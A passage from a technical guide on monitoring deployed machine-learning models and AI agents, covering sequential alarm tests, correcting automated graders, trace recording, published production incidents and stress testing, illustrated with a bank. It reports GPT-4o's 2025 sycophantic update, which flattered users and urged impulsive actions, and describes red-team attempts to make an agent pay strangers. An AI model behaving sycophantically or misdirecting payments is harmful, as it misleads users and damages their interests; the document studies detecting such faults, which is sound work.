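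If the error rate is 8%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.08 × ln 2 + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) = 0.0163 per case. For the score to reach 20, its logarithm must grow by ln 20 = 3.00, which takes roughly 180 labelled cases. It takes slightly more in practice because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. For example, 15 errors in 184 cases give a score of about 25. Seven errors in the same number of cases, about as many as a 4% rate would produce, give 0.07.

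A stricter guarantee needs surprisingly few extra labels:

| Alarm level | Highest chance of ever raising a false alarm | Labelled cases needed at 8% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 140 |
| 20 | 5% | about 180 |
| 100 | 1% | about 280 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 420 |

A lender with 1,000 loans a year would collect 180 outcomes in a little over two months, after waiting a year for the first. The alarm would be evidence that the error rate is above 4%, but it wouldn't show that the rate had passed the bank's limit of 7%. To test 8% against 7%, the bank would multiply by 8/7 for each error and by 0.92/0.93 for each correct prediction, and would need about 4,000 cases.

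A long period of normal performance also delays detection, because it shrinks the score. After 1,000 loans at a 4% error rate, the score has typically fallen to about two millionths. If the error rate then doubles, the score has to climb back from there, and the alarm takes about 1,000 cases instead of 180. The bank can avoid this by starting a new score with every loan and adding the scores together, a procedure known as Shiryaev-Roberts. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length, which is the average number of loans before a false alarm. With an alarm level of 10,000, that average would be at least 10,000 loans, and a doubling of the error rate would take up to about 600 cases to detect.

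### Testing for harm instead of any change

The same bets can also produce a range of plausible error rates. The analyst bets against each possible rate and discards the rate once that bet reaches 20. The remaining rates form a *confidence sequence*, a range with at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the monitoring. For an ordinary 95% confidence interval, that guarantee holds only at a single moment chosen in advance. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops this construction.

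Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied confidence sequences to models in use. Their method computes an upper limit for the error rate before release and a lower limit for the error rate since release. The lower limit remains valid however often it is checked. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance, which for the bank would be its margin of three percentage points.

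They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. They gave the network batches of 50 images, either clean or with one of three distortions, and repeated each test 50 times. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, though it is probably the mildest of the three distortions to a human eye. In a second test, which added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm. A drift test on the inputs could have raised alarms for all of these distortions.

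In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up detection while still ignoring harmless changes. Their method ranks each new prediction error by size among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets that the ranks are not equally likely and multiplies its winnings, as in the bank's test. When the mix of inputs shifts, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, much like the importance weighting in the previous section. A second score, which uses only the inputs, helps show whether the inputs or their relation to the answers has changed.

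The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm across 200 runs. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

The weighting did not cause this gain, since an unweighted version was just as fast. The weighting helped in a test with a harmless change in the inputs. The predictions had become more reliable, yet the unweighted version raised an alarm, while the weighted version did not. The gap between the two methods in the table also nearly disappeared when both used restarts and an average run length, with delays of 102 and 111 cases on the medical data. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that the mathematical guarantee needs. Prinster and colleagues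 have corrected this and say it does not affect their experiments.

Both methods need a label for every case they use. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced that need by using another model's predictions in place of missing labels and a few true labels to correct for its errors. At each step they had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In a test with gradually worsening photographs, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method using only the true labels. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm. In a test with a language model answering questions, the limit was passed at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 for their method and 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's. The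 alarms came only modestly earlier in both tests, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many organisations would find too high.

### Defaults that arrive together

The bank's 5% guarantee fails when borrowers default together. If five of them lose their jobs at the same factory and stop paying, the score could rise from 1 to 32, which is enough to cause an alarm.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how much this assumption matters. They attached a betting test to software that corrects forecasts as it runs, and fed it five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. With the false-alarm limit at 5%, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data without dependence, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Some of the 135 may have detected real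 changes, because nobody had checked that the real streams were stable, and consecutive labels in the experiment overlapped almost completely. Even so, the 5% limit did not predict how often alarms would go off in use. Han and Qu recommend running a detector on data without a change and publishing the number of alarms along with the guarantee. The bank could do this with loans from several ordinary years.

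A detector without a guarantee can also perform better on particular data than one with a guarantee. In Farran's simulations, ADWIN, which has no guarantee for continuous use, raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and detected a sudden change after 27 cases. Farran's own method, which has a guarantee, raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and took 77 cases to detect the change.

### Seasonal changes

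Suppose the bank's error rate is 5% every January and 3% every July. A test against a constant 4% would count each January's 5% as evidence of a fault. With enough years of data, the bank can compare each January with earlier ones. It can't do this for cycles that don't follow the calendar, such as changes in interest rates.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the models predict too few early repayments even if they still rank borrowers correctly. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and checks only whether they came from the borrowers with high scores. A separate test tracks the overall level of early repayments.

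Xu ran both tests on loans from January 2016 to August 2025, with an alarm level of 20 and two models, one retrained every January and one left unchanged since 2015. The level test raised an alarm for both models in January 2018 and was above 20 in about 70 of the 116 months. The test of which borrowers repaid early never reached 20 for either model. A lender would have concluded that it should adjust the predicted level but did not need to rebuild the model. A more sensitive version, which restarts every month, detected in April 2018 that the unchanged model's scores had become less closely related to early repayment, but it guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average.

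Xu also found that chance and changes in the mix of loans could account for 70% of the monthly variance in how well the retrained model ranked borrowers (95% interval 48% to 100%), even if the relation between scores and repayment stayed the same. A manager who investigated every dip on the dashboard would mostly be investigating dips of this kind.

### Slow decline

The bank's test is a bet on a rise to 8%. If the error rate settles at 6%, the score takes about 1,900 cases to reach 20. Below about 5.8%, the score tends to shrink, so a slow rise from 4% to 5.5% would probably never cause an alarm. The bank can divide its starting stake among several bets, such as 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%. An average of fair bets is still fair, so the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, but a rise to 8% takes somewhat longer to detect. Small rises still take longer than large ones, and even a test designed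 for 6% would need about 660 cases to detect a rise from 4% to 6%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method stays valid under slow drift because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which also changes slowly. If the bank's model had an error rate of 4% for one year and 8% from then on, the average would take another three years to reach 7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, which again means accepting an average run length.

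A problem that begins with a few customers is similar. Farran simulated a change that spread in three stages to more kinds of input. The method with the guarantee needed an average of 1,919 cases to detect it, compared with 189 for a gradual change that affected all inputs. ADWIN took 115.

### Many subgroups at once

The bank may want to know whether the model has become worse in any of 20 districts. If it runs a separate test for each at an alarm level of 20, it can expect up to one false alarm, and the chance of at least one is as high as 64% if the districts are independent. Raising the level to 400 in every district would bring the overall chance back to 5%, but detecting a doubled error rate would then take about 370 cases from the affected district. If the districts are equally large, the bank would make about 7,400 loans across all 20 in that time.

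*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) uses a less strict rule, which lowers the level a score must reach when several groups show evidence at the same time. With scores like the bank's, if ten districts had all reached 40, that would be enough to report all ten. The rule limits the expected share of reports that are false, instead of the chance of any false report.

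They also prove that a restarting detector cannot limit that share at every moment. Such a detector eventually raises a false alarm even if no group ever changes, and if the bank writes its report at that moment, everything in the report is false. This is true even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 observations on average. They propose limiting the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. A bank that accepts a 5% error over 10,000 observations would allow 0.05/10,000 per observation.

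### Alarms that staff stop reading

All these calculations assume that somebody responds to the alarm. If the bank's model fails once a year and its daily test also produces 18 false alarms in that time, only one alarm in 19 signals a real failure. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said that too many false alarms tired them out, and that they silenced alerts that might have pointed to real drops in performance.

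Hospitals have studied this *alarm fatigue* for longer. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% require no action. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* concludes that the greatest danger is the habit of assuming that an alarm is probably harmless, and links this habit to delayed responses to life-threatening heart rhythms. Staff in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* wanted to adapt alarm levels to individual patients but said people rarely did so. A bank's engineers could form the same habit in the same way, though responding late would usually lose money rather than lives.

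It is harder to say how common the problem is among AI teams. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Some mentioned false alarms and trouble setting thresholds, but only about a third answered the question on difficulties. About 40% of participants needed three days or more to find and fix a problem, so a detector that raises the alarm an hour sooner would make little difference to them.

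Filtering can reduce the number of alerts people have to review. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes software that cut the alerts from a large cloud-computing system by 95%, from 300,000 a day. That still left about ten a minute, so the software also grouped the remaining alerts and decided which groups needed an engineer. It also proposed over 300 changes to the alert rules. Engineers adopted nearly 100, which prevented more than 50,000 false alarms a day.

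### Setting the threshold from the costs

The usual levels of 5% and 20 are conventions. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) gives a rule for choosing a level from the costs. An organisation should act when the probability that the model is out of date exceeds

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose an unnecessary investigation costs the bank $10,000 and a year of lending with an 8% error rate costs it $100,000. The bank should then investigate once the probability of a real problem exceeds 10/110, or about 9%.

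The bank can convert this probability into an alarm level if it knows roughly how common such problems are. If 1 model in 100 has this problem when monitoring begins, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The score multiplies those odds, so the bank reaches the required odds of 1 to 10 at a score of 9.9. Even a score of 20 corresponds to only a 17% probability that the model has the problem. The 5% guarantee only limits how often a sound model causes an alarm, so it does not mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right.

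The costs are guesses, but rough figures can be enough. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a company for which an intervention costs about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day. Retraining then pays if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. The paper recommends doubling and halving the costs to see whether the decision changes. If the bank does this with the cost of an investigation, its alarm level ranges from about 5 to about 20.

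The harm a false alarm does also depends on the response. In Han and Qu's experiment, each alarm automatically made the software adapt faster, and during one episode in the weather data this made the forecast error 12 times as large as without the alarms. The bank could set a low alarm level for asking an analyst to look at the data and a much higher one for withdrawing the model. Banking supervisors also use graded responses under the Basel rules on models of trading losses. For a fault in the agent that could send customers' money to strangers at a cost of $1 million, the same calculation gives an alarm level just below 1. The score starts at 1, so the bank should look for that fault before it has any evidence of a change.

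## Monitoring language models and agents

To find a fault that sends customers' money to strangers, the bank has to recognise it in the agent's records. The bank can eventually check the credit model by counting defaults, but it has no list of correct answers for the agent, because the agent produces free text and actions, and there may be many good ways to explain why a payment failed.

An agent can also act badly on the way to a good final answer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, notes that a run can take hundreds of steps but is usually scored only on its final state. If the bank's agent opened three strangers' accounts before it found the right one, checking the final payment would not reveal this.

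### Recording what the agent did

To see the route, the bank needs a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces. A trace consists of *spans*, and each span is a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a single call to a model, which either returns an answer or requests a tool, meaning other software that the agent can use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for whole agents. A payment by the bank's agent might leave this trace:

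| Span | What it records | Who runs the software |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | Agent's name, conversation identifier | Provider |
| Model call | Request to look up an account | Provider |
| Account lookup | Account found | Bank |
| Model call | Request to pay, with amount and recipient | Provider |
| Payment | Success or error | Bank |
| Model call | Confirmation to the customer | Provider |

If money goes to the wrong account, the bank can compare the third span with the fourth to see whether the lookup returned the wrong account or the model changed a correct one.

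The comparison works only if both companies' software attaches the same identifier to every span. Otherwise the bank has to match records by time and amount. A separate identifier links the traces from one conversation, but under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software has to record it only when it is readily available. Rubinlake's *Langfuse Trial*, a review of one monitoring tool, warns that teams get a reliable picture only if they record every relevant step. Some AI use is never recorded, and participants in the NIST study said that organisations do not know which AI systems their staff use on personal devices.

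Traces often omit the conversation. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry's software for OpenAI models records prompts and answers only if someone turns this on. An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that records the text to offer a way to turn recording off, partly because users may type sensitive information. The bank can count failed payments and slow replies without the text, but it needs the text to judge whether an answer was right. Recording it creates a second copy of customers' private messages that the bank must protect.

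The conventions are also still changing. Their status is "Development", and OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep using the older version by default. Two suppliers could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and still give the same field different names.

### Choosing what to grade

Ordinary code can check some things in every trace, such as whether the amount paid equals the amount the customer confirmed. These checks cost little to run and give the same result each time. Code can't assess whether the agent explained a fee correctly, so organisations use an *automated grader*, a model that scores or classifies another model's outputs, for questions like this. The grader gets the conversation, a question and preferably written criteria for the answer.

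Langfuse, an open-source tool, is one way to organise this. Its "rules" select which records to score, and its "evaluators" define how to score them (Wochinger, 2026, *Set up production evaluations with ease*). Langfuse shows users how many records from the past seven days match a rule and what grading them would cost, so they can lower the sampling rate before switching the rule on. It also runs checks written in code and has queues for human review. An organisation can run it on its own servers, which would suit a bank that is not allowed to send conversations to another company. Arize's Phoenix and the open-source MLflow also record and grade traces. Whichever tool the bank picks, it still has to write the grading criteria and find out how often the grader is wrong.

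Sampling saves money but misses rare faults. If the bank grades 1% of its 100,000 daily conversations, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 appears in the sample about once every ten days. The bank could instead grade every conversation that involves a payment and 1% of the rest. It can also run tests with simulated users to look for rare faults before any customer encounters them.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

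Suppose the bank grades every conversation for a while, and the grader flags 3% of them as bad. The bank has compared the grader with human reviewers. Its *sensitivity*, the share of bad conversations that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of good conversations that it leaves alone, is 98%. The true rate of bad conversations is then

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

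Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated graders. For one day at the bank it gives these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations | 1,026 | 256 | 1,282 |
| Good conversations | 1,974 | 96,744 | 98,718 |
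| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Only about a third of the flagged conversations are bad, because good conversations are so common that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the bad ones. A manager who reported the raw 3% flag rate would overstate the problem more than twofold.

The estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be zero at a specificity of 97%, because false positives alone would account for all the flags, and 2.5% at 99%. The bank therefore needs many human labels to measure the grader's errors. If reviewers read 500 random conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to more than 2.5%, and if they read 5,000, it runs from roughly 0.8% to 1.8%.

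Those 5,000 labels would give a better estimate without the grader. Reviewers would find about 64 bad conversations among them, which alone gives an interval of 1.0% to 1.6%. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected grader improves on human labels alone only if it is accurate enough and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met this condition, though one grader did on an easier benchmark. For a rare fault, the bank should estimate the rate from a random sample read by people. The grader is more useful for finding examples, since one in three conversations it flags is bad, compared with one in 78 picked at random.

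A method called *prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

share bad among labelled cases + λ × (share flagged among all cases − share flagged among labelled cases)

The weight λ depends on how good the grader is, and for the bank it would be about 0.34. Suppose reviewers find that 1.4% of their sample is bad, and the grader flagged 3.2% of that sample but 3.0% of all conversations. The sample probably contained slightly too many bad conversations, so the estimate falls to 1.4% − 0.34 × 0.2% ≈ 1.3%. The interval is about 14% narrower than with human labels alone, which is a modest gain. A poor grader does little harm because its weight is near zero.

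Either correction can fail if the grader makes different mistakes on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used graders to compare two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

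These graders were weak. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, compared with 0.78 for the bank's grader. The bank would still need new labels whenever the provider changed the model behind the agent, because the grader's measured rates of 80% and 98% might no longer apply. If the model stayed the same and only the number of bad conversations rose, the Rogan-Gladen formula would still work with the old labels, as Lee and colleagues show, but prediction-powered inference would need recent ones.

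Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes such results state whether they are corrected and report the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals and the number of human labels used to estimate them.

### How far graders agree with people

Most studies report how often a grader and a person agree, which can mislead when faults are rare. The bank's grader agrees with reviewers on 97.8% of conversations. A grader that never flagged anything would agree on 98.7%. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

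kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader that flags nothing scores 0, and the bank's grader scores 0.47.

Recent graders closely match people's decisions when they have detailed criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), on agents that write software specifications, two people agreed on 89.6% of 852 decisions, and a single grader's decisions matched a person's on 89.9%. Kappa was about 0.75 in both cases. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5's decisions matched a person's on 96% of 941 decisions about agents' work, with a kappa of 0.90. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for graders with written notes on what the agent should achieve, but it counts ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates the figures.

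Long traces are harder to grade. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three graders with the majority vote of three people on 200 cases from coding agents. The graders agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read the required file. They were worse at judging whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log. The bank could therefore replace "Did the agent handle this properly?" with several narrower questions, such as whether it confirmed the recipient before paying.

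Some qualities may be too vague for a grader to judge. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), graders and people scored how well an agent's trace supported its conclusions. Their scores were within one point in 98% of 50 cases, but the correlation was −0.14, so the grader could not tell better cases from worse ones. People may also disagree about such qualities. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied agents that plan experiments, the correlation between experts was 0.65 for individual traces, and the correlations between experts and the grader were 0.59 and 0.72.

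A larger grader isn't always better. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared several graders with people on 128 runs by a phone agent. Larger models did not agree with people more closely, and the full version of GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected many runs that people had passed. Adding graders also helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *SLR-Eval*, a majority vote of nine grader judgements agreed with the two reviewers only about one percentage point more often than a single judgement did.

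The bank needs its own comparison because most of these tests come from software work, and bad outcomes are far more common in the tests than in customer service. Langfuse's *Evaluation Overview* also advises users to compare a grader with human labels before relying on it for monitoring.

Reviewing 3,000 flagged conversations a day by hand, at two minutes each, would take 100 hours, the work of about a dozen people. The bank could instead have staff read every flagged conversation that involved a payment and a random sample of the other flagged ones. Staff should also read some conversations that the grader did not flag, or the bank will never learn what the grader misses. Only about one in 380 unflagged conversations is bad, so finding these misses will be slow. Rao and colleagues list as one barrier to monitoring that human review is difficult to expand as quickly as the AI systems themselves.

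### Grouping conversations without reading them

A grader answers only the questions it is given. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find uses and problems that nobody had thought to ask about. It works in five steps:

1. A model describes each conversation in a phrase, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
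3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details, and a further check removes any group whose summary still contains them.
5. The system sorts the groups into a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.

Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group but not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations, one day's worth at the bank, cost $48.81. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern not visible in any single conversation.

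At the bank, a growing group of conversations labeled "customer asks why a payment went out twice" could reveal a fault that no grader was checking for. But the minimum group size, which protects privacy, also hides rare faults. Ten affected customers a day might never reach that minimum unless the bank combined several weeks of conversations. Anthropic left business customers out of its published analyses, so the bank would need its own version of the system.

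The groups can also mislead. Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research teams each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May of that year. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in nearly all of them. The appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". It also warns that the summaries sometimes overstate safety problems.

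Researchers disagree about how well the system protects privacy. For the 2026 studies, Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published summaries, but it identified no one. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private facts from up to 65% of artificial medical conversations in a local copy of the system. They argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out such an attack. Anthropic considers attacks of this kind possible but impractical. A bank should probably limit access to the summaries as well as to the conversations.

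### Faults that reached users

Two companies have published accounts of faults that their tests missed. The first concerns an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, or excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-release test results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their reactions.

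OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage data and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, which is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

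OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting the fault. The bank would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customer ratings alone, because a customer who is wrongly told that a fee does not apply will be pleased with the answer until the fee appears on their statement.

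Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 took much longer to find. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, a second put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, and a third sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. The faults overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, more than three weeks after the first fault began. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not at first connect them with a routine change that day to how it distributed requests among servers.

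An average over all requests would barely have shown the problem. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, and 20% are bad on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 5.12%. If the traces record which servers handled each request, the company can compare the two rates directly. Some users were also affected much more than average, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same wrong server. The stray characters were easier to check for, and Anthropic has since added a test for them.

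In the spring of 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, caused similar complaints. One was the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic made the other two deliberately. It lowered the default for how long the model reasons, and it added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing any decline. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction.

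| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

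User feedback played a part in every one of these discoveries. This suggests that the bank should treat complaints as monitoring data and record the date of every change to the agent, including changes made by the provider, so that it can compare the complaints with the changes. These cases do not show that internal monitoring rarely works, because a company has less reason to publish a fault that it caught before anyone else noticed.

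A customer's own records can also help reveal faults. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic has not confirmed every part of her analysis, but the symptoms largely match the faults it reported. If the bank kept its own traces, it could run the same kind of check on its agent without access to the provider's servers. It could not restore an older model itself, but it could stop the agent from making payments until the provider had found the cause.

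## What makes a test a stress test

The bank can also look for faults before they reach customers, by running stress tests. A stress test has five parts, and for the bank's two AI systems they might look like this:

| Part | Credit model | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: the conditions of the test | A recession puts more borrowers out of work | The bank's account-lookup software keeps failing |
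| Severity: how far they depart from normal | The unemployed share of borrowers rises from 5% to 15% | One lookup in five returns an error |
| Measured outcome | Share of predictions that are wrong | Share of payments that go to the wrong person |
| Limit, set beforehand | 7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Action if the result exceeds the limit | Tighten lending rules and rebuild the model | Stop the agent from making payments until the provider fixes it |

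The limit has to be set before the test because people can easily excuse a bad result afterwards. A manager who has not committed to a limit can see an error rate of 7.8% and decide that 8% is tolerable in a recession. Agreeing on the action beforehand prevents a similar problem, in which everyone accepts that the system failed but nobody acts.

Many exercises have only a scenario and a measured outcome. "Scenario analysis" is a better name for these, and they are useful when nobody knows yet what result would be acceptable.

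### How it differs from other tests

A stress test compares a system with a limit that depends on its use, whereas a benchmark compares systems with one another. A model could rank first on a benchmark of credit models and still exceed the bank's 7% limit in a recession.

A *load test* increases the volume of work. The bank could send the agent 500,000 conversations in a day instead of 100,000, then measure how long replies take and how many requests fail. Load tests usually measure speed and availability, not whether the answers are right. But Thinking Machines found that the number of requests a server processes at once can change a language model's answers, so the bank should grade some of the answers too.

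A *robustness test* makes small changes to the inputs, such as typing errors or a slightly different income, and checks whether the output is still right. A credit model could pass such a test and still fail in a recession, when applicants with the same income and debts become less likely to repay than before.

In *red teaming*, people or models act as adversaries and search for failures. A red team might spend a week trying to persuade the agent to pay a stranger. If it succeeds, the bank has found a fault to fix but doesn't know how often it would occur in use, because the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work. If it fails, the agent may be safe or the team may have lacked skill. The bank can turn a successful attack into a stress test, for instance by putting it into 1% of a simulated day's conversations and counting how often the agent pays the stranger.

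### A recession for the credit model

Suppose the model is wrong about 3% of employed borrowers and 23% of unemployed ones. At present 5% of borrowers are unemployed, so the overall error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 23% = 4%. The table compares this case with two versions of a recession.

| | Normal | Recession A | Recession B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed share | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Error rate, employed | 3% | 3% | 3% |
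| Error rate, unemployed | 23% | 23% | 35% |
| Overall error rate | 4% | 6% | 7.8% |
| Within the 7% limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

Recession A changes only the mix of borrowers, which is data drift. The bank can use importance weighting to calculate the result from loans it already has, assuming that the error rate within each group stays the same.

A recession probably breaks that assumption. Someone who is out of work when few companies are hiring takes longer to find a job and is more likely to run out of savings. Recession B includes this effect, a form of concept drift, and the model fails. If error rates within the groups can only rise, the result for recession A is the lowest the bank should expect. A bank that tested only changes in the mix would have passed a model that a realistic recession could push past its limit.

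The employed borrowers matter more than the table suggests. The bank records whether people have a job when they apply, and some who do will lose it later. This group is 85% of borrowers even in the recession, so if its error rate rose from 3% to just 4.2%, the model would exceed the limit with the rate for the unemployed still at 23%.

The 35% is an assumption, and the bank needs some basis for it. The best basis would be records of its own loans from an earlier recession, if it has any. Other lenders' records can at least show whether a change of this size is possible. In the LendingClub loans that Shoeibi and colleagues studied, the default rate rose by about half between 2013 and 2016, without a recession. That is about the same proportional increase as from 23% to 35%. Some of the LendingClub increase may have come from a change in who was borrowing.

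Even the 23% may be uncertain. If the bank has outcomes for 1,000 loans, only about 50 of them went to unemployed people, and the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 14% to 36%. In normal conditions this uncertainty hardly affects the overall error rate, because the group is so small. In recession A the overall error rate could be anywhere from under 5% to about 8%, so the bank could not tell whether the model had passed. Stress tests often give extra weight to the cases for which an organisation has the least data.

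### Starting from failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with the failure and works backward to the conditions that would cause it. If the error rate in each group stays the same, the overall error rate is 3% plus 0.2 times the unemployed share. It reaches 7% when that share is 20%, four times the present level.

The bank can repeat the calculation for other error rates among the unemployed. Each row below is a combination that brings the overall rate to exactly 7%.

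| Unemployed share | Error rate among the unemployed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 12.5% | 35% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 20% | 23% |

The bank can produce this table without forecasting a recession. Its managers may disagree about how bad the next one will be, but they can still discuss whether the scenario in each row could happen. The first row seems far-fetched, but the last three do not.

The table also helps with monitoring. The bank knows on the day of application whether a person has a job, so it could set an alarm for when the unemployed share of applicants reaches, say, 12%. That is just below the share at which the model would fail if the error rate among the unemployed had risen to 35%. This threshold is less arbitrary than a fixed PSI threshold because the bank bases it on the harm it wants to avoid.

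A reverse stress test finds only the failures that result from changing the variables the analyst chose. This one would not show that the model also fails when a data feed breaks. With dozens of variables, there are too many combinations to test by hand, so testers search them with simulators, software that stands in for real users, data or surroundings.

The bank has no formula to solve for the agent, but it can still reason backwards from a failure. Money might reach a stranger if the lookup returned two customers with the same name, the agent picked the wrong one, and the customer confirmed the payment without reading the details. The bank can test that scenario, but it can't work out the probability this way.

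### Severe but plausible

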